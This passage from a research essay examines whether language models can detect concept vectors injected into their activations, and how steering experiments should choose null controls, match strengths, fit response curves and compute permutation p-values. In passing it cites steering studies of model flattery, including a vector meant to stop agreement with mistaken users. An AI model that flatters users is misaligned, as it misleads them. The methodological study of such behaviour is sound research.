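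Gemma is clearly more sensitive to some directions than this calculation assumes, because detection ranges from 0% to 100% across concepts. The length of the concept vector explains little of that range. Detection also depends on more than one direction. If it depended on only one, then for any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A couldn't both trigger detection, because they point in opposite directions. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both did 23.3% of the time.

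Macar and colleagues also measured detection while moving from the average vector of poorly detected concepts towards, and then past, the average vector of well-detected ones. Neither average represents a particular concept. Detection followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50% slightly beyond the second average. A real threshold probably underlies this curve, but it reflects how the model decides whether to report a disturbance.

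The study doesn't inject random vectors, so nobody has tested whether Gemma's gates respond to them. It does use a random direction as a control in a different experiment. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests made Gemma much more likely to report injections. In similar experiments on several models, removing a random direction usually didn't help. The effect is therefore specific to the refusal direction, but this control doesn't show which injected vectors a model can detect.

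### A default "no" that comes from training

The original Gemma model, before its developers trained it to be an assistant, reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Strength | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
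| Assistant | 4 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Assistant, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

At strength 4, the base model and the assistant have nearly the same detection rate, but only the trials without an injection show that the base model is guessing. The gates' activity pattern is also much weaker in the base model, which suggests that the mechanism develops during later training.

Macar and colleagues traced this ability in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. When they ran this training themselves, the model reported an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When they randomly swapped the better and worse answers in the training pairs, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

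Adding a single fixed vector, trained for the purpose, raised Gemma's detection of unfamiliar concepts by about 75 points without adding false reports. The vector worked like the constant bias in the theory of noisy detectors, bringing the model closer to its threshold. But it also made Gemma worse at recognising answers that someone else had written on its behalf, so it didn't improve self-knowledge in general.

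### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

Injecting a vector may make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by using the same injections with unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" They measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". At the first layer and the highest strength, injection raised this difference by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

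The paper reports an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% for Llama in the strongest case, but this counts any shift from the model's usual preference for "no". That preference was 3.96 logits, so a shift of 3.19 logits towards "yes" would still leave "no" ahead. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" would rise from about 2% to 32%.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, extends the test to 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question and to unrelated factual questions by about the same amount, but models varied. In Qwen-1.7B, the answer to the detection question shifted 4.14 logits further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions did, while in Qwen-32B it shifted 2.83 logits less. The post argues that injection makes models less certain, shrinking the gap between "yes" and "no" towards zero. In several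 models, injection also pushed answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", which a general preference for "yes" can't explain.

The post also criticises Lindsey's control. Lindsey had asked Claude 20 unrelated questions and found that injection didn't increase the rate of "yes" answers. But logits can change without a visible change in that rate. Suppose injection adds 3 to the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit on every question. If this difference starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice in a sample of answers. If it starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. Unrelated questions are therefore a good control only if the model starts out about as confident in "no" on them as it does on the detection question.

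However, shrinking the gap can't be the whole explanation. If the gap shrinks to zero, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so shrinking alone should produce at most about 50% "yes" answers. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, so something must have favoured "yes" for those concepts.

Hahami and colleagues also found two abilities that neither explanation accounts for. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, Llama could pick out the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Neither task involves answering "yes" or "no". Llama succeeded at both only when the injections were in early layers. Because both tasks used concept vectors, they show that Llama can use information about a disturbance, but not that the disturbance has to be a concept.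 In the similar test described earlier, models rarely located isotropic vectors.

### Removing the vector before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems with a different design in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only from what remained in its stored activations.

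With a plain prompt, injecting a vector raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the experimenters added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. But with the same document, Llama-3.3-70B claimed to detect an injection 97% of the time when there wasn't one.

In Qwen, questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is reassuring, but here too a small change in probability can hide a large change in logits. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift in an unrelated question would be detectable if it started at 0.01%, since it would rise to 0.8%, but not if it started at 0.001%, since it would rise to 0.08%. Questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts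 they shifted more than the question about injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with Gaussian noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. On one prompt, though, noise raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. These results rule out the idea that any vector of that length is enough. They don't rule out a general detector of disturbances, because Gaussian noise probably disturbs the network less than a concept vector of the same length. Testing longer noise vectors, or differences between unrelated texts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

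### Naming the concept

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model identify which concept someone injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. They read the answer from a late layer instead of the final output, because the last few layers weakened the signal. With the best prompt, the answers contained 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. Qwen identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

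Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. With the explanatory document in the prompt, Qwen chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the correct answer, but also in 43% of all trials. Still, an average of 1.05 bits of information remained with that prompt, which neither noise nor a preference for "yes" would produce.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that this result shows only that the effects of the injection persist. The model may use the leftover concept to choose a number without recognising that anyone injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The information was also greatest with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance, so naming a concept doesn't mean the model has detected an injection.

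Lederman and Mahowald think that models detect a disturbance without knowing what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen, but correct naming peaked at only 13.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. (Macar and colleagues found that Gemma would reliably report apples with no injection at all if the prompt called the trial "Trial 30". Their 0% false-positive rate covers only trials numbered 1 to 10.)

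Stopping the injection just before Qwen answered hardly changed how often it reported an injection, but for injections in later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. This suggests that in Lindsey's original design, the continuing injection helps the model name the concept after it has claimed to detect something.

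Their controls show that part of the detection rate comes from how the question is framed. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it clearly reported its own injection more often, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. Its reports about itself were more frequent than any of these, so some of the effect remains after the controls, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

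### What a random vector tests

A response to a random vector can support one claim and count against another. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the vectors are long enough to disturb the model.

| Explanation | Reports a thought after a random vector | Becomes more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions | Says "yes" when asked about the wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection makes "yes" more likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
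| The model detects any disturbance | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model detects this concept | No | No | No |

Lindsey's nine detections therefore support the claim that Claude detects disturbances in general rather than only particular concepts. They can't rule out a push towards "yes", because that would produce the same response. Ruling it out depends on the unrelated questions, and Lindsey's 20 questions do so only to the extent that they could have revealed a change in logits.

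The last column comes from another experiment in *Introspection or entropy?*, which injected either "oceans", for example, or a very different concept such as "masquerades", then asked models whether they had detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more readily when the concepts matched. The post treats this as evidence against introspection. It is good evidence that the models did not detect the specific concept in that setup, but a model that accurately detected every disturbance and ignored the word "oceans" in the question would give the same result.

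A member of the *Latent Introspection* team objected in a comment that the post's experiment left the vector active while the models answered, which adds noise to the logits. Repeating the matching test with the vector removed before the question would show whether this noise hid a real difference.

A general detector might also respond to things other than injected vectors. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2026) in which models that reported injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. If that finding holds, the models may be detecting something unusual without being able to identify whether it came from their activations or the prompt.

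A model's failure to respond to random vectors is informative only if the vectors were strong enough. If Lindsey had stopped at strength 4, where concept vectors already worked well, the random-vector control would have suggested that Claude could detect only meaningful directions.

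## Choosing null controls and testing a curve against them

To tie a threshold to a concept, a researcher has to show that comparable pushes without the concept don't produce the same threshold. A null control is a push that lacks the property under test but otherwise matches the tested push. But a push has a length, an angle, a sign and a method of construction, and a control can match only some of these. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) makes the same point about shuffled signals in neuroscience. The properties a shuffling method leaves unchanged define the hypothesis it tests, so there is no single correct null.

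### What each control rules out

In this table, the target is the concept direction under test. A control can rule out an explanation if the target's curve clearly differs from the control's.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | The model would have behaved this way anyway | Everything that any push would do |
| Isotropic direction of equal size | Any push of this size has the effect | Pushes along the axes where activations vary most have larger effects |
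| Covariance-matched direction | The variance of real activations explains the effect | Finer structure that real activations have and Gaussian ones lack |
| Random-difference direction | Any average of differences between real activations has the effect | Effects shared by all coherent contrasts between two kinds of text |
| Contrastive recipe with shuffled labels | The prompts or the averaging produce the effect | The shuffled direction may still contain much of the concept |
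| Unrelated concept | Any coherent contrast has the effect | Hidden overlap between the two concepts |
| Reversed sign | The push does damage that doesn't depend on its sign | Small random pushes also have opposite effects when reversed |
| Fresh noise on each trial | Any disturbance of this size is enough | Noise redrawn for every token partly averages out, so it is weaker than a fixed vector of equal length |
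| Unrelated outcome measure | The push changes all answers alike | Changes too small to show up in that measure |
| Untrained model | The architecture or the analysis produces the curve | Anything that training adds for every direction |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how informative a control can be when it uses the same training procedure as the experiment. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, with 97.3% accuracy. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. It reached 92.8%, so memorising words could account for most of the first score. A simpler linear probe did almost as well on the real tags (97.2%) but reached only 71.2% on the random ones.

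A control can also contain the information it is supposed to lack. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on random tags, and questions the assumption that activations hold no information about such tags.

In steering, directions built from shuffled labels can also resemble the target direction. *SteerCheck* tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. Of 320 directions built from the same prompts with shuffled labels, a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the target. Only four had a larger effect than the target, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Those four are nearly copies of the target, so their larger effects are only weak evidence against it. The paper recommends publishing these cosines, which requires no extra model runs.

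A later experiment in the same paper used balanced signs, flipping exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. If each pair contains the same amount of the concept, balanced signs cancel it completely. But the true labelling is not one of the balanced arrangements, so the p-value is only approximate.

A steering direction can fail to outperform null directions even when their average effect is zero. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and flattery. Isotropic directions and shuffled-label directions both had average effects near zero. The contrastive directions exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the isotropic effects at 96% of the settings tested, but exceeded the same percentile of the shuffled-label effects at only 72.5%. The gap may arise because some shuffled-label directions still point partly towards the concept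 and others partly away from it, so their effects vary widely but cancel on average.

Researchers can also design a shuffle to rule out a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to recognise internal states that help a model answer correctly. Early states in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat the control. Steering experiments can similarly shuffle only among prompts of similar length or topic.

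Unrelated concepts are a harder test than random vectors, as the bookshelf vector in GLM-5 showed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives figures for both. In Qwen, the target direction had a normalised effect of 0.544, which was larger than the 0.175 for a random direction of equal length but smaller than the effects of three other structured directions, which ranged from 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the target had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. A researcher who tested only the random direction would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the target in Qwen, as it was in Llama.

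The outcome measure needs a control as well. *SteerCheck* repeated its test with users who were right, in two models and with two scoring methods. In all four cases, the vector raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result most papers would report. In three cases, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vector may just have made the model disagree. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* kept the task fixed and swapped the answer labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

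An untrained model can be used to check the analysis itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper gets a similar result from a randomly initialised language model, whose activations appear to encode whether film reviews are positive. It also suggests intermediate controls, such as a trained model with one block of layers reset or a checkpoint from partway through training. Tests on untrained models have already shown that the architecture alone is not enough to produce activation plateaus, so repeating those tests for each new concept adds little.

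Random differences and unrelated concepts are the most useful controls for testing whether a threshold is specific to a concept. Random differences control for the method used to construct the direction, and unrelated concepts also control for the effects of having any coherent contrast. Isotropic directions are worth including because they make results comparable across papers, but a difference from them is only weak evidence that the threshold is specific to the concept.

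### Matching the strength

Suppose the target direction has its threshold at a length of 10, while random directions have theirs at 30. The target looks special if the researcher compares pushes of equal length. But the difference may disappear if the researcher instead matches pushes by how much they change the model's predictions, because the random pushes are then three times as long.

*SteerCheck* gives the approximation behind this. For a small push of strength α along v, the total change in the output is

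KL ≈ ½ α² (vᵀFv)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the predictions change in each direction. The change in a behaviour score s is about α(v · ∇s), where ∇s is the direction that raises the score fastest. Take two directions that raise the score equally per unit of length, and suppose vᵀFv is 1 for one and 9 for the other. At equal length they have the same effect on the score. At equal KL divergence, the first has three times the effect of the second, because it can be three times as long.

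The right comparison depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a vector changes refusal in particular, matching by total change removes the effect of general disturbance to the output. If the claim is that later layers respond unusually early to a direction, matching by total change would erase that early response. Matching on the quantity that the curve plots is even worse, because every direction then gives the same curve by construction.

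*SteerCheck* and Raj avoid some of this circularity by measuring KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Raj used 48 prompts about the six other behaviours and rescaled each random direction until its KL divergence was within 10% of the target's. This succeeded for 94.7% of the directions overall but only 82.0% in Mistral. Leaving out the failures can bias the null, because directions that can't reach the required KL divergence are probably unusual in other ways.

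In *SteerCheck*, isotropic directions produced on average 26.5% of the target's effect at equal KL divergence, all of it in the intended direction. Someone comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed that quarter to the concept. In Raj's experiments, the corresponding average was close to zero. Random perturbations can shift a behaviour systematically in one setup and not in another, which is a reason to measure the null each time.

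Both papers compare single points in this way. To compare whole curves, a researcher would have to match the KL divergence at several levels and measure the behaviour score at each.

Matching by angle removes differences in length, which also removes most of the confound from subtracting the base activation. But a rotation also discards the part of the direction that lies along the base activation. If that part matters, the target will look weaker under rotation than in ordinary steering, which adds the whole vector. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane, so its natural control is a plane through two random directions. Five of six models showed little or no steering effect in such planes. A plane with only one random direction is not a null control, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to steer in that setup.

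Activations have different lengths at different depths, so comparing layers requires another adjustment. Raj gives the length of each push as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer.

A sensible default is to plot internal responses against angle and behaviour against relative length, then repeat the comparison with one other kind of matching. A difference that appears under both kinds of matching is much easier to believe. If it appears under only one, the researcher should report which.

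### Fitting the same curve to every direction

Comparing directions at a single strength can confuse a difference in where their response curves rise with a difference in the curves' shape or height. Suppose two curves have the same shape and saturation height, but the first reaches its midpoint at a strength of 10 and the second at 20. If the curves are moderately steep, the first response is 8.5 times as large as the second at a strength of 10, but only 6% larger at 40.

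Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real models when comparing steering in ordinary chat with steering in the same model working as an agent with tools. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, steering seemed to have a larger effect in the agent than in chat at one steering strength and a smaller effect at another. For one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the two effects went from 10.05 to 0.835. Pinto proposes comparing the midpoints of the whole curves.

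A common choice is the four-parameter logistic curve from pharmacology:

R(x) = L + (H − L) / (1 + (m/x)ᵏ)

Here x is the strength, L the height of the initial flat stretch, H the saturation height, m the midpoint and k the steepness. If the threshold is defined as the strength at which the response has risen 10% of the way from L to H, it equals m / 9^(1/k). With m = 30° and k = 4, the threshold is 17.3°, and tripling the strength from there brings the response to 90% of the way. With k = 20, an increase of about 25% would be enough.

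Defining the threshold as a fraction of each curve's total rise keeps it separate from the saturation height. Suppose two directions both have m = 30° and k = 4, but one saturates at 100 and the other at 200. If the threshold is a fixed response of 20, the first crosses it at 21.2° and the second at 17.3°, so the second seems to act earlier even though the curves differ only in height.

The fit needs enough data around the bend. Pinto requires at least five strengths, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the curve's midpoint between them. Only one of 25 pairs of curves in an earlier data set met this rule. Five strengths is a bare minimum for a curve with four parameters, since it leaves only one spare point for detecting a bad fit.

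A logistic fit can fail badly even with enough points. In one of Pinto's cases, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to −0.005 at 43, after the text had become incoherent. A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so the fit followed the collapse. The agent's fitted midpoint was 20.4 units above chat's, but in the raw data the agent crossed 0.5 at a strength 3.6 units below chat's. Pinto excluded the case. Researchers should report the crossing point from the raw data alongside the fitted midpoint, and measure coherence separately.

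Some null directions will never leave the flat stretch, and dropping them would distort the comparison. Suppose three of 99 null directions have a threshold as low as the target's and 50 never respond. The target is clearly unusual among all 99, but less so among the 49 that respond. Because the test below uses only ranks, a researcher can record the threshold of an unresponsive direction as "higher than any strength tested".

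### Counting null directions

For each property of the curve, the researcher counts how many null directions are at least as extreme as the target. If there are N null directions and b of them qualify, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

The threshold, slope and saturation height each have a separate b and p. "Extreme" usually means low for the threshold, and it means steep for the slope and high for the saturation height.

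The added 1 is the target itself. If the target were another draw from the null family, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 directions, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(N + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value, so 19 null directions can't give one below 0.05, and 99 can't give one below 0.01, whatever the target's curve looks like.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that the simpler formula b/N gives p-values that are too small. With 20 null directions, accepting b/N ≤ 0.05 means accepting any target that ranks first or second out of 21, which a meaningless direction would do 9.5% of the time. The problem is worse across many tests. In their example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect. No correction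 for multiple tests can remove those, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Testing every direction in a large SAE would create the same problem.

Raj used 20 directions for each kind of null and treated the comparison with their 97.5th percentile as descriptive. This is right because a meaningless direction would score higher than all 20 about 4.8% of the time.

The formula also assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is interchangeable with the shuffled ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out this assumption formally for shuffled data. For shuffled labels, it means that swapping the two labels within a pair would make no difference. For isotropic directions, the assumption is already known to be false, because a contrastive direction comes from real activations, which don't spread evenly. A small p-value then only confirms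 that the target isn't a typical isotropic direction. The same p-value against random differences is more informative.

### One random vector is one observation

Running one random vector on 500 prompts gives a precise estimate of that vector's effect but almost no information about other random vectors. For this test, N is therefore 1 and the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes an experiment on whether leaves rot at different rates at depths of 1 and 10 metres. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A statistical test on the 16 bags can show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of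 those that used statistical tests.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction as a control when steering an OLMo model. The random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The tested direction had much larger effects, but the paper rightly describes a single random direction as a limited control. One draw cannot show whether a shift of 7 points is typical of random directions or unusually large.

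For a fixed number of model runs, it is therefore better to test more random directions than to use more prompts per direction. Suppose random directions change a behaviour rate of about 30% by amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimate of the average null effect has a standard error of about 5 points with one direction and 5,000 prompts, but about 0.8 points with 100 directions and 50 prompts each. The target direction should be tested on the same 50 prompts, because noisier measurements produce more extreme values and unequal noise would make the ranking unfair.

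*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five Gaussian vectors and found that its main averages barely changed from one to another. That is reassuring about the averages, but five directions are still few for a significance test, because the smallest p-value they can give is 0.17.

The target side has the same problem, because the 109 combinations of model, behaviour, sign and strength in Raj's comparison come from only 28 steering vectors, one for each behaviour in each model. Each vector comes from one set of prompts, so a result for one vector may not hold for the concept. Raj checked this for flattery by building new vectors from either political questions or questions about language research, then testing each on the other topic. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only nine.

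### Correcting for a search

Researchers usually test a direction at more than one combination of layer and strength. Raj first scanned every layer, then tried nine layers with eight non-zero strengths each, for 72 settings per behaviour. With so many settings, a useless direction would pass a test at the 5% level in at least one of them far more than 5% of the time.

One remedy is to choose the setting on some prompts and test it on others. Raj fixed the layer and strength before looking at the test prompts. The average effect was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the test set, so luck with particular prompts had played little part. The comparison with random directions still isn't completely fair, because they were tested at the layer that suited the target best, and some might have had larger effects at other layers.

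The full correction is to search every null direction over the same layers and strengths as the target, then compare the target's best result with each null direction's best. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied this correction to a search over SAE features. The largest difference in feature activity between two kinds of text was 31.55. The experimenters shuffled the text labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The comparison is fair even though the largest difference may come from a different feature each time.

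Brain researchers use a related method when an effect covers several neighbouring locations. *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (2026) explains that they group adjacent locations that pass a preset level, add up the test statistics in each group, and compare the largest total with the largest totals from shuffled data. Layers and strengths also have neighbours, so the method would work for them too. A significant group would show an effect somewhere in that range, but not which layer it comes from.

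For a few planned tests, Holm's correction is simpler. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the one before it to match. *SteerCheck* planned to compare its target with three families of null directions at a level of 0.01. With 100 directions per family, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, so no comparison could have passed. With 320 per family, no isotropic direction beat the target, and neither did any direction drawn from the main axes of variation, so both comparisons passed with an adjusted p-value of 3/321, or about 0.009. Four shuffled-label directions beat the target, so that comparison failed at 5/321, or about 0.016.

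### Testing for a breakpoint

None of this establishes that a curve has a sharp bend. The standard tool in toxicology and epidemiology, according to *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal* (2023), is segmented regression, which joins straight lines at unknown points. With one break, the curve is

y = a + βx + δ · max(0, x − ψ)

where ψ is the breakpoint and δ the change in slope there. The fitting procedure will return some value of ψ even if the data have no bend. *Robust bent line regression* (2016) therefore recommends testing whether a breakpoint exists before estimating where it is.

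An ordinary test of whether δ is zero gives p-values that are too small, because the procedure has already searched along the curve for the most convincing breakpoint. Searching over layers causes the same problem. The Davies test corrects for the search by using the largest test statistic over a list of candidate breakpoints. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) used this test to look for a bend in the relation between the period and brightness of pulsating stars.

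But these tests compare a bent line with a straight one, so a smooth curve with no breakpoint can pass them. For example, y = x² has no breakpoint, but between 0 and 10 a straight line explains 93.8% of its variance and a line with one break explains 99.6%. With little noise, the test would report a highly significant breakpoint at 5, or at 10 if the range were 0 to 20. KL divergence is prone to this error because it grows with the square of the strength for small perturbations.

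A fairer test makes the smooth curve the null hypothesis. The researcher fits a smooth curve, such as the logistic, to the real data, simulates 999 data sets from it with realistic noise, and fits both the smooth and the broken curve to each. If b of the simulated sets favor the broken curve at least as much as the real data did, the p-value is again (1 + b)/(1 + 999). Changing the range of strengths is also a useful check, since a real breakpoint should stay in the same place.

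Testing a finite set of strengths cannot distinguish a true jump from a very steep slope. If the response is at 5% of its final height at 17° and at 95% at 18°, the researcher can conclude only that the change takes less than about one degree. Even a breakpoint that passes every test is not evidence about the concept until the researcher has run the same test on the null directions.

### A hypothetical case

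The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a contrastive direction for formal tone and suspects that the model has a dedicated mechanism for it. Before looking at the results, they choose the threshold as the main measure and fix the layer. They then draw 99 random-difference directions, rotate the same 30 base activations along each direction in steps of 2°, and fit a logistic curve to the median response for each direction.

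| Property | Target | Null directions at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an activation plateau | Yes | 99 of 99 | 1.00 |
| Threshold | 18° | 3 of 99 | 0.04 |
| Steepness k | 4 | 27 of 99 | 0.28 |
| Saturation height | 140 | 41 of 99 | 0.42 |

The graded-response criterion relies on the first row, where the target is indistinguishable from the random directions. The target curve's steepness and saturation height are also typical of these directions. Only the location of its threshold is specific to the target, at the 5% level and relative to this family of directions.

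Naming the threshold in advance matters here because if the researcher had tested threshold, steepness and saturation height without choosing one beforehand, Holm's correction would raise the p-value from 0.04 to 0.12. The result is also imprecise because, with only three of 99 directions at or below 18°, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%. If 30 of 999 directions were that low, the range would shrink to roughly 2% to 4%.

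Next, suppose the researcher builds contrastive directions for 39 unrelated concepts, such as past against present tense, and 12 have thresholds of 18° or less. The p-value is 13/40, or 0.33, so a threshold this low is common among coherent contrasts. If none of the 39 were that low, the p-value would be 0.025, and the threshold would be unusual even for a contrastive direction. The researcher could then rebuild the vector from fresh prompts and test mixtures to see whether the exponent p (unrelated to the p-value) exceeds 2.
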